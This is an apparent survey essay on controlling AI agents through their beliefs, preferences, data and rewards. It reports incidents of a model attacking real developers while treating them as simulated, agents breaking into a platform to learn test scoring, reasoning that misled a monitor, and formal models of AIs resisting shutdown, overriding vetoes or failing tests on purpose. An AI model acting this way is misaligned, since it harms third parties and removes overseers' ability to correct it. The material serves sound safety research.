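Mythos 5 behaved similarly in the British government exercise described earlier. The agent wrote that the code-sharing website GitHub was probably real, but it still treated the developers there as part of the exercise, iTnews reports. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time without a warning and 13% of the time when warned beforehand that the attack could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself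 in 2% of replays, and in only 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran their own replications for AISI, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They got similar results with models from other developers.

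### A belief that lasts can still be dangerous

On one reading, these incidents are encouraging for a principal that relies on shaping an AI's beliefs. A false belief from a few lines of instructions survived hours of contrary evidence, so beliefs can last much longer than the theory predicts.

The content of the belief may be part of the reason. A delegate that believes its surroundings are staged can explain almost anything it sees as part of the staging, so its evidence has the same weakness as the tests with a shared flaw. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and thinks that 2% of simulations could perfectly imitate a real network, no amount of evidence from the network can bring those odds below about 2 to 1.

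This can't excuse what Mythos 5 did, because those odds still leave a one-in-three chance of harming real people. Suppose the delegate gains 1 from succeeding in a simulated exercise and loses 50 from attacking a real system. It should then stop if the chance that the system is real is above about 2%. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and carried on.

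The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Bayes's rule can't explain this difference either. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased. The model's drive to finish the task seems to have affected how it read the evidence, whereas the theory assumes that its reading of the evidence determines whether it finishes the task.

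That bias makes the incidents much less encouraging. The belief that survived was false, gave the models a reason to continue, and led to harm. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. AISI also found that errors in Mythos 5's reasoning never led it to conclude that its targets were real, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

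A principal usually wants to plant a belief that restrains its delegate, such as that a useful library is unsafe. A delegate that reasons this way would probably look for excuses to drop that belief. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a restraining belief would last.

They also complicate the idea of keeping an AI unsure whether a task is a test, because that uncertainty could restrain some AIs but make others reckless. In Chen and colleagues' model, it restrains the misaligned AI, which gains nothing from misbehaving in a test. Mythos 5, however, was trying to complete the exercise, and it treated the possibility that nothing was real as permission to use methods it would otherwise have rejected.

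Anthropic suspects that training contributed to this. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the tendency isn't fixed. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

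Anthropic also continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that reward behavior such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Developers have good reason to continue this kind of training. If it works, their models will respond to evidence more as the theory predicts, and false beliefs of every kind should become harder to maintain.

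### Evidence about the principal

AI agents may also investigate their principal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

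### What incidents cannot establish

These incidents weren't experiments. Nobody gave the same models the same exercises and truthfully told them that they were on the internet, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the false belief. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the incidents were isolated and should be interpreted cautiously. The replays partly address this problem because they change one thing at a time. But each set begins in the middle of a single transcript, often after the model has already done something harmful, and another AI usually judges the results.

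The cases are also selected. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 evaluation runs for unauthorized access, and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A search like this would miss a model that realized it was on the real internet and stayed within its task, so it can't show how often models respond well to such evidence.

The British exercise gives a better idea of how often agents take unsanctioned actions. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, so the model stayed within its task about four times in five. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the usual safeguards, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

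The models' beliefs are the hardest thing to establish, because most of the evidence is what the models wrote. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have inferred so much from the models' own statements. It had since examined Mythos 5's internal activity at 234 points where the model mentioned that its surroundings were simulated. At 19% of those points, a tool that translates this activity into words gave some sign that the model took its surroundings to be real. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

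A model's written reasoning can also mislead the systems that developers use to catch such behavior. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

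## Does an AI's uncertainty about human wishes last once it can study people?

One influential proposal for controlling an AI through its beliefs relies on the fact that the AI doesn't know exactly what people want, rather than on a designed signal or a planted falsehood. If the AI is trying to satisfy people and knows it might be wrong about how, it has a reason to let them correct it. But an AI that is good at gathering evidence can also study people, so its uncertainty may not last.

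The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the proposal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the framework behind it, now usually called an assistance game. A human and an AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI starts with a prior over the possibilities and learns from what the human does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. The AI has a plan worth U to the human but isn't sure what U is. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the AI off. If the human always judges correctly, deferring to the human is never worse for the AI than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the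 AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

This gives a misaligned AI no reason to defer. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the result assumes that the AI is already trying to maximize the human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

### What deferring is worth

An AI that defers gets U if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad. An AI that decides alone gets the plan's average worth, or 0 if that average is negative. The gain from deferring is therefore

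E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of the information that the AI gets from the human's decision. In the table, the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

| σ | Chance that the plan is bad | Gain from deferring | Human error rate above which the AI goes ahead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
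| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The mean stays at 1 only for illustration. Real evidence about people would also change it, and an AI that started at σ = 2 would sometimes discover that its plan was bad or a close call. If it studied people until σ was 0.5, its gain from deferring, averaged over everything it might find, would fall from 0.40 to about 0.02. Most of the remaining gain comes from close calls, so the AI would still ask about those but would stop asking about plans it felt sure of.

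### How human error tips the balance

The last column of the table assumes that the human is equally likely to give the wrong answer however much is at stake. The expected loss from the human's errors is then the error rate times the average absolute value of U. As the AI learns, the gain from deferring shrinks towards zero but this loss doesn't, so the AI eventually does better by not deferring, even to a very reliable human.

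Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a milder assumption, that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Even then, an AI that is certain what the human wants will defer only if the human never makes a mistake. They don't think failing to defer is always bad. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected worth of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice raises this to 40.5. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, the assistant does better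 to book without asking.

Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. The theorem that free evidence never hurts gives an AI a reason to listen to people, but not to obey them. At an error rate of 2%, for example, the assistant loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would make the booking whatever she said.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of evidence about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. An AI with other sources might disable its off switch, use those sources to learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself. Like the persuasion model, the proposal therefore depends on the AI having only one source of evidence.

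Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer runs to switch it off. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

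If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose it expects that people, left to themselves, would achieve 60% of what it could achieve for them if it knew their wishes. Shutdown is worth 0.6 to it and guessing 0.5, so if those were its only options, it would let the programmer switch it off. But it could also resist, find out which theory is true, and act on that. This is worth 1 minus the value lost in finding out, so the AI prefers it whenever that loss is below 0.4. With a million theories instead of two, a guess would be almost worthless, but resisting and investigating would be as attractive as before, as long as finding the answer lost no more value.

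If the AI can foresee that it will learn what it needs and then act alone, it already has a reason to protect itself, so it may resist before it finishes its research.

The argument assumes that the AI can resist shutdown, that it can learn without using many resources, and that it expects to achieve more than people would without it. These conditions don't make the outcome bad for people if the AI learns what they want. The danger arises when none of the AI's theories about what people want is true. In the example, people might want neither paperclips nor staples, and then every theory the AI could settle on would be wrong.

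### Two related results

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) how an AI's deference fades even when nobody disables an off switch. In each round of their model, a human gives an order, and the AI either obeys or does what it now thinks the human would prefer. The human makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. They prove that the best possible AI obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

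The human benefits from this disobedience if the AI's model is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated AIs with the wrong list of things the human might care about. When the list left something out, the AI obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. An AI whose list included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still ended up doing as well as possible. A designer who is unsure whether something belongs on the list should therefore include it.

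*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error in the AI's reward function that the AI doesn't know it might have. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake flips a sign, so the AI values the action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI therefore values the action at either 2 or 54, both higher than 1, and takes it even when θ is 1 and the action is worth −50 to the human.

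The faulty AI is as uncertain about θ as a sound one, but its uncertainty doesn't protect anyone, because it prefers the same action whatever θ is. If the human orders it to shut down, it can explain the order only as a random slip, since its reward function never makes shutdown the best choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so they should expect to lose by using this AI. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can expect to gain 0.9, unless the AI finds a way to avoid the situations in which the order works.

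### Would an AI that had learned what people want need to defer?

Russell replied to the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better one a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. He also argued that if the AI ended up with a goal so close to the true one that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

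Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce an AI that acts well. But he thinks any rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from what they value, and that the AI wouldn't let them fix it. The two disagree mainly about whether the AI's model of human wishes could be wrong in a way that no correction can fix.

With a good prior, Russell's reply seems right. Suppose an AI at σ = 0.5 thinks people wrongly reject good plans, and wrongly accept bad ones, 5% of the time. A veto lowers its estimate of the plan's worth from 1 to about 0.66, so it still prefers to go ahead. If its beliefs are accurate, 69% of the vetoes it overrides are mistaken, and people gain on average.

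An AI with a bad prior reasons the same way as one with a good prior, so it can't tell from its own calculation which it has. If its model leaves out the harm that people object to, it attributes their veto to human error and carries on. Neth makes a similar point about the purpose of the off switch. Designers wanted a machine that would defer even if they failed to specify its goal correctly, but now they have to specify its prior correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

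The AI's prior might not include the right goal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If some human values can't be weighed on a single scale, every hypothesis the AI considers is false, and more evidence will only make it more confident in the one that fits best.

Another objection in the Astral Codex Ten essay was that nobody knew how to build uncertainty about human goals into systems trained by deep learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has partly answered this. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in a version of Minecraft without being told what the structure is, and people rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. However, a prior over buildings is much easier to write than one over everything people care about.

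### Could some uncertainty be impossible to remove?

People may not know what they want until they face a choice, so an AI might never learn all their wishes by studying them. But uncertainty alone isn't a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI that can't learn any more about its goal acts exactly as if its average estimate were true. Suppose the AI's uncertainty, σ, stays at 2 forever, but people know no more than the AI does and approve 90% of plans at random. Deferring is then worth 0.9, compared with 1 for going ahead.

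The AI's remaining uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if people can resolve that uncertainty and the AI can do so only by letting them decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives one condition under which the AI can always defer, which is that it sees only a garbled version of what the human sees. An AI that investigates better than its overseers doesn't meet this condition. Informing the overseers better doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

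*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) asks whether designers could choose priors that favor deferring. One way would be to make the AI believe its observations of people are less accurate than they are, so that it stays uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Such a belief would also be a planted falsehood that the AI could test. If it believed its estimates of people's wishes had a typical error of 2, when the true figure was 0.5, it would notice that its predictions were consistently more accurate than it expected. Each prediction it could check would favor the truth by about 2.5 to 1 on average, so five or six would overturn initial odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the falsehood.

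A broad prior is a better defense because it doesn't require the AI to believe anything false. But it helps only until the AI's evidence rules out the extra possibilities, and it can't help with a possibility that nobody thought to include.

### Do changing wishes keep the question open?

An AI whose prior allows for people changing their minds can never finish learning what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant whose user may have different preferences in each round, and measures how much the two lose through imperfect cooperation.

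How much deference this preserves depends on how fast wishes change compared with how often the AI can study them. Suppose a plan's worth to people drifts over a year with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an AI learns their wishes perfectly once a year, its uncertainty σ climbs back to 0.5 just before the next study. If it then estimates the plan's worth at 1, it gains 0.004 by deferring. If it studies them every month, σ never rises above about 0.14 and the gain is practically zero. An AI that is better at studying people can keep up with faster changes.

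Letting the AI treat human wishes as changeable also creates a risk that it will try to change them. Neth worries that an assistant could have a reason to make its user's preferences easier to satisfy. The 2026 model excludes this by fixing the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. If the prior leaves out the true wishes, allowing for change doesn't add them, and the AI just moves from one wrong hypothesis to another.

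### Newer replies

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that an AI's deference can depend on how it interprets people, as well as on how uncertain it is. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, so they put their block at the side.

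A robot that assumes people act only to complete the task treats a first block placed at the side as 2-to-1 evidence for the first shape, because someone building the second could have started with either block. If it began with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second shape, it will still finish the wrong one, and the person can't do anything in that step to stop it. A robot that expects people to choose their actions as messages reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first. As the person approaches full rationality, this robot approaches certainty about the right shape, as long as its starting belief in that shape was above zero.

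This helps an AI that doubts the right hypothesis, but only if its prior gives that hypothesis some probability, because Bayes's rule can't raise a probability from zero. The proof also covers only tasks in which the person can signal each goal with a different action without penalty.

An AI might also defer because it doubts its competence. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an AI that treats its goal as settled has a reason, other things equal, to make a human veto less likely, even if its goal is human welfare. It could do this by influencing the few people who hold the veto, without harming anyone else. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that expects oversight to catch its mistakes in pursuing the goal. Such an AI could know exactly what people want and still value being corrected.

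This reason also weakens as the AI improves, but more slowly when failures do more harm. Consider a plan that is worth 1 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, and a person who catches every failure but sometimes blocks a good plan by mistake. If 3% of the AI's plans fail, it does better to defer to the person even if they block 60% of the good ones. If 0.1% fail, deferring is better only if the person blocks no more than about 2% of the good ones. This reason also depends on the AI counting its failures correctly. Carey's faulty AI would record its worst actions as its greatest successes, so it would see no need to have its work checked.

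## What can a principal do when it cannot fix the delegate's beliefs?

A delegate that runs its own tests, checks its principal's claims and studies the people it works for will usually end up close to the truth. The principal can still choose a delegate whose investigations are useful, change what the delegate wants, limit what it can see, reward what it does, or keep the decision for itself. Most of these require some influence over the delegate's goals or options, which belief-based control was meant to make unnecessary.

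### When the principal wants the delegate to investigate

In Ilinov and colleagues' example of the president and the minister, the minister chooses between two policies, only one of which is right. Both want the right one, and the president is 80% sure that it is the first. The minister can find out for certain but loses 0.3 by doing so, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. The president bears none of that loss.

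A minister who shares the president's view expects a payoff of 0.8 from choosing the first policy at once and 0.7 from finding out which policy is right, so this minister doesn't investigate. By the president's estimate, the decision is then right 80% of the time. A minister who thinks either policy is equally likely to be right expects 0.5 from guessing and 0.7 from investigating, so this minister investigates and always chooses the right policy. The president therefore gains by appointing a minister with a different opinion, as long as that minister gives each policy less than a 70% chance of being right.

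In this example, the minister learns everything or nothing. Suppose a delegate can instead gather any amount of evidence, with effort measured by entropy as before. It takes more care to be right in the case it thinks more likely, so a delegate that strongly doubts the principal's view makes too many mistakes in the case the principal expects. Ilinov and colleagues show that the best delegate leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. Its odds should be the square root of the principal's, however much effort evidence takes. A principal that gives the first policy odds of 4 to 1 should choose a delegate that gives it odds of 2 to 1.

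The table gives the share of right decisions that a principal who is 80% sure would expect from three delegates.

| Information cost λ | Delegate is 80% sure | Delegate is 67% sure | Delegate is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 91% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

At λ = 1, the most doubtful delegate does worse than one that never investigates. At λ = 0.25, all three delegates investigate so thoroughly that their priors hardly matter. Choosing a delegate for its priors is therefore most useful when evidence is fairly hard to gather, and it matters less as AI systems become better investigators.

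Ilinov and colleagues compare this method with others. A principal could get the same choices by paying a delegate that shares its beliefs to pick the less likely option. At λ = 0.5, a payment of about 0.26 for each such choice makes the 80% delegate behave exactly like the 67% one. The payments average about 0.05 per decision and raise the share of right decisions by only 0.03, so they would not be worth making if the principal paid in money. In the two-policy case, paying for right decisions can't improve on the best-chosen delegate either. Banning the likelier policy would make the delegate think harder about the rest, but also rule out the choice that is most often right. In their model, such a ban never helps.

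*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies a delegate whose preferences differ from the principal's. In their model, the principal can gain by banning a safe option so that the delegate has to investigate the others. Some disagreement helps the principal, because it loses less by banning an option that only the delegate favored.

Both results depend on the principal wanting better-informed decisions. The principal in the running example wants caution under all conditions. Suppose learning the conditions lowers the delegate's utility by 0.3. A delegate whose prior for risk is between 0.3 and 0.7 will learn them and be cautious only on the 30 risky tasks in every 100. A delegate whose prior is above 0.7 does not investigate and is cautious on all 100. This principal therefore wants a delegate so sure of risk that it does not investigate. If learning lowers the delegate's utility by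 only 0.1, its prior has to be above 0.9 for this to happen, although the true rate of risk is still 0.3.

Suppose the principal gets 1 for a right decision and an extra b whenever the delegate is cautious. An investigating delegate is then worth 1 + 0.3b to the principal, and a delegate that is always cautious is worth 0.3 + b. The two are equal at b = 1, which is where the principal's preference for doubt reverses. When b is below 1, the principal would still choose boldness on a task it knew to be safe, so it agrees with the delegate once the facts are known. When b is above 1, the principal wants caution even on safe tasks, so it again pre-empts investigations with its own evidence.

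### Why a preference can outlast a belief

Misaligned beliefs and misaligned preferences can produce the same behavior. Ilinov and colleagues prove that, in their model, any pattern of choices a principal can get by picking a delegate with a suitable prior, it can also get by picking one with suitable preferences, and vice versa. Someone who saw only how often the delegate made each choice could not tell whether its beliefs or its preferences explained them. Similarly, a developer whose AI avoids a software library may not know whether the AI thinks the library is faulty or simply prefers the alternative. The proof requires a delegate that basically wants to match its action to the conditions. If the delegate has other goals, changing its preferences can sometimes achieve more than any change in its beliefs.

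The two differ once the delegate gets new evidence. If the delegate in the running example gets a bonus τ whenever it is cautious, caution is worth p + τ to it and boldness is worth 1 − p. It is therefore cautious when its belief p is at least (1 − τ)/2. The table compares delegates that are cautious on every task until they can test the conditions.

| Delegate | Caution without evidence | Caution with a test that is right 80% of the time | Caution with a perfect test |
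|---|---|---|---|
| Planted prior of 0.6 | 100% | 38% | 30% |
| Planted prior of 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Accurate prior of 0.3, bonus of 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 30% |
| Accurate prior of 0.3, bonus of 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A mild preference for caution is no more reliable than a mild belief in danger, because it determines the delegate's choice only while the delegate is unsure. If the bonus for caution is larger than what the delegate loses by misjudging a task, the delegate will be cautious whatever evidence it finds about the conditions. A prior belief in danger has this effect only if the delegate is certain of it.

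The principal must be able to give the delegate this preference, but a principal that could do so reliably would have had little need to control the delegate through its beliefs.

### Acting as if an event were impossible

A related method makes a delegate act as if it held a false belief, while its actual beliefs stay accurate. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effective disbelief. It is one of several techniques that change an agent's reward to make the agent indifferent to some feature of its surroundings.

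They explain this with a bet on a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that has no idea how the coin will land will do the same if its total reward is fixed at some constant whenever the coin lands heads. Losing the bet when the coin lands heads doesn't change that agent's reward, so it considers only what happens if the coin lands tails.

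Let Z be the event that the designer wants the agent to disregard, R the agent's ordinary reward, and c the constant it gets if Z happens. The agent's expected reward is

P(not Z) × E[R | not Z] + P(Z) × c.

If the agent can't influence Z, its choices affect only E[R | not Z]. It therefore does whatever would be best if Z were impossible, even if it correctly thinks Z is 99% likely. It also has no reason to investigate Z, because learning more about the chance of Z wouldn't improve its decision.

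A principal that wants caution could use this method by giving the delegate a fixed reward on every safe task, whatever it does. The delegate would then act as if all tasks were risky. If a scan lowered its belief in risk from 30% to 1%, it would still be cautious, because its actions would affect its reward only in that 1% of cases. But if the scan proved that the task was safe, every plan would earn the same reward, and the delegate might do anything. The principal would need to add a small bonus for caution to make it cautious in those cases.

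Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that such indifference would persist even in an agent much more capable than the people controlling it, and that designers could apply it to a reward too complex for them to understand. They also note some demanding conditions.

An agent that will bet against an event at any odds won't prepare for it. For example, if its designers have made it disregard a power failure, it won't spend anything on a backup, however likely a failure is. This may be acceptable if the event is rare or harmless, but may be dangerous otherwise.

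The delegate must also be unable to influence the event. If it could choose its tasks, and expected to earn less on risky ones than the fixed reward for safe ones, it would seek out safe tasks. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the general problem with a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later sells drinks at the bar. Its designers reward it for serving people with wristbands, so it gives a wristband to everyone. One solution is to base the reward on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification. The robot can't influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

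The designers have to do these calculations with the agent's own model of the world, which may be inaccurate. They can do this if they wrote that model. For a language model, they would need to know how it represents the event and its probability, and current methods of reading a language model's beliefs are not reliable enough for that. Unlike belief-based control, the method also assumes that the agent pursues the reward its designers specify.

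### Limiting what the delegate can see

A principal that cannot change the delegate's beliefs or goals may still be able to withhold data from it. The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* analyzes a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned or hostile. The AI chooses which patients in a group to treat. A treatment that works is worth 1 to the designer, one that fails is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer fixes the share of the group that the AI must treat and limits how much the AI's data can reveal about whom the treatment will help.

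Suppose the treatment would work for half of the group, the AI has to treat half, and its data can never put a patient's chance of success below 30% or above 70%. Count each success as 1 and each failure as −1. An aligned AI treats the patients with a 70% chance, which is worth an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per patient treated, or 0.2 per member of the group. A hostile AI treats those with a 30% chance, which is worth −0.2 per member. The designer can therefore gain or lose at most 0.2 per member of the group.

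*Friend or Foe* assumes that these limits cover everything the AI uses. An AI that investigates might find a variable outside them, for example by working out a withheld test result from a patient's prescriptions. If this variable showed exactly whom the treatment would help, the range would widen to between −0.5 and +0.5. An aligned AI would do more good and a hostile one more harm, but the designer would have accepted the arrangement expecting much smaller gains and losses.

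If the AI's data is unrestricted, fixing the treatment rate alone still leaves the designer risking one unit of loss for each unit of possible gain. Limiting the data asymmetrically can improve this ratio. For a group that the treatment would probably not help, the designer should let the AI identify patients who are sure to benefit, but not those who are sure to be harmed. For a group that the treatment would probably help, the designer should do the reverse.

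In the paper's example, the treatment would work for 4/9 of the group, and the designer weights the worst case 5/8 and the best case 3/8. Under the best design, the AI never puts a patient's chance of success below 1/3, and it treats only 1/6 of the group. The third row of the table adds an AI that finds a fully revealing variable on its own.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
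| Unrestricted data, AI treats 4/9 | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Lopsided limits, AI treats 1/6 | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Lopsided limits, but the AI finds its own variable | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new variable triples the worst-case loss but adds nothing to the best case, because an aligned AI could already pick out enough patients who were sure to benefit. With that risk, this designer would have done better not to use the AI at all. The lopsided design is therefore more vulnerable to independent evidence than the symmetrical one, where the possible gain also rises.

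The limit on the treatment rate still holds when the limits on data fail. However much the AI learns, it can't harm more than the 1/6 of patients it treats, and the designer can check that share without understanding how the AI chose the patients. Limits on actions don't depend on what the delegate knows, which is a good reason to combine them with limits on data.

The designer can also decide group by group whether to use the AI. *Friend or Foe* finds that a designer should be most willing to rely on it where the case for treatment is close to even. If the treatment works for 44%, 70% and 10% of patients in three age groups, a designer who grows more cautious should stop using the AI first for the 10% group, then for the 70% group, and last for the 44% group. Where the base rate already gives a clear answer, the AI adds less and the designer's limits provide less protection.

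Developers of language models can restrict data earlier, by removing subjects from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models lacked this knowledge, did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and resisted attempts to restore it by further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool might.

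O'Brien and colleagues added another safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and found that it complemented the filtering. None of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. They also report trouble scaling up training on synthetic documents, the method developers use to plant beliefs.

Unlike planting a falsehood, filtering gives the model no false belief for evidence to contradict. A developer can also admit to the gap in the model's knowledge without making filtering much less effective, so filtering fits well with the honesty policies described earlier. But the gap lasts only while the model can't look the subject up, so a developer that relies on filtering has to control the model's search results, files and conversations as well as its training data.

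### Rewarding what the delegate does

Bergemann and colleagues model an AI that may have its own beliefs and source of information, as well as unknown goals and abilities. The AI first reports something about itself, which could include its behavior in a test. The designer responds with a recommendation and a schedule of rewards fixed in advance. The AI then receives its private evidence and acts. The designer has to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile, even for an AI that considers lying in its report and then disobeying the recommendation.

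The bonus of 1.1 for caution is a simple reward of this kind. It is enough if the principal wants the same action every time, but it may not be if the principal wants the action to fit the conditions.

Suppose the principal wants caution on risky tasks and boldness on safe ones, and the delegate wants the opposite. The delegate has a private test that is right 80% of the time, after which it puts the probability that the task is risky at either 0.63 or 0.10. The principal wants caution at 0.63 and boldness at 0.10. Without rewards, those choices are worth 0.37 and 0.10 to the delegate, a total of 0.47. If it swapped them, it would get 0.63 and 0.90, a total of 1.53.

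A reward that depends only on the action can't change this comparison, because the delegate takes each action once either way and the rewards add the same amount to both totals. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, once the delegate has reported honestly, rewards for actions alone can support a policy if and only if the delegate can't gain in total by exchanging its actions among the different pieces of evidence it might receive. In this example, a bonus could make the delegate always cautious or always bold, but it couldn't make the delegate cautious only where it should be.

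To do that, the principal has to base the reward on the conditions as well. Bergemann and colleagues describe what rewards can achieve with different measurements, assuming the designer can make the rewards as large as it likes.

| What the principal can measure | What rewards can achieve |
|---|---|
| Neither the action nor the conditions | Nothing |
| Only the conditions | An honest report of what the AI believes about them |
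| Only the action | The same incentives in all conditions |
| Both, exactly | The principal's preferred action every time |

Imperfect measurements can be enough to guide the delegate if the rewards are large. Suppose the principal later records whether each task was risky, and the record is right with probability m. The principal gives the delegate a reward B when its action fits the record. A delegate that knows whether a task is risky but can't foresee mistakes in the record does what the principal wants when B(2m − 1) is greater than 1. At m = 0.9, a reward above 1.25 is enough, and at m = 0.6 the reward has to be above 5. Large rewards could be expensive for an employer, but Bergemann and colleagues note that raising an AI's reward need not cost any money.

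Large rewards, however, give the delegate a strong reason to study the record. If it can tell where the record will be wrong, it will take the action the record will count as right, even when that action is wrong. With m = 0.9, it would then take the wrong action on 10% of tasks, and increasing B would not help. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for this kind of knowledge about how their test was scored. Better investigation by the delegate therefore undermines rewards when the measurements are flawed, but if they are sound, the principal loses nothing when the delegate learns the truth about its tasks.

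The designer also has to work out which kind of AI it is dealing with, and a capable AI can pretend to be less capable. Bergemann and colleagues analyze this problem for an AI that tends to go further than the designer would like, such as by overspending. Suppose each task needs a budget between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the designer's loss is the square of the difference between what the AI spends and what the task needs. If the designer knows that the AI wants to overspend by b, the best cap on spending is 1 − b.

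Suppose one possible AI can spend at most 0.8 and wants to overspend by 0.1, while the other can spend 1 and wants to overspend by 0.4. The designer would like to leave the weaker one uncapped and cap the stronger one at 0.6. But under those terms, the stronger AI will fail the test on purpose to avoid the cap. If the designer thinks the two are equally likely, it does best to ignore the test and cap both at about 0.71.

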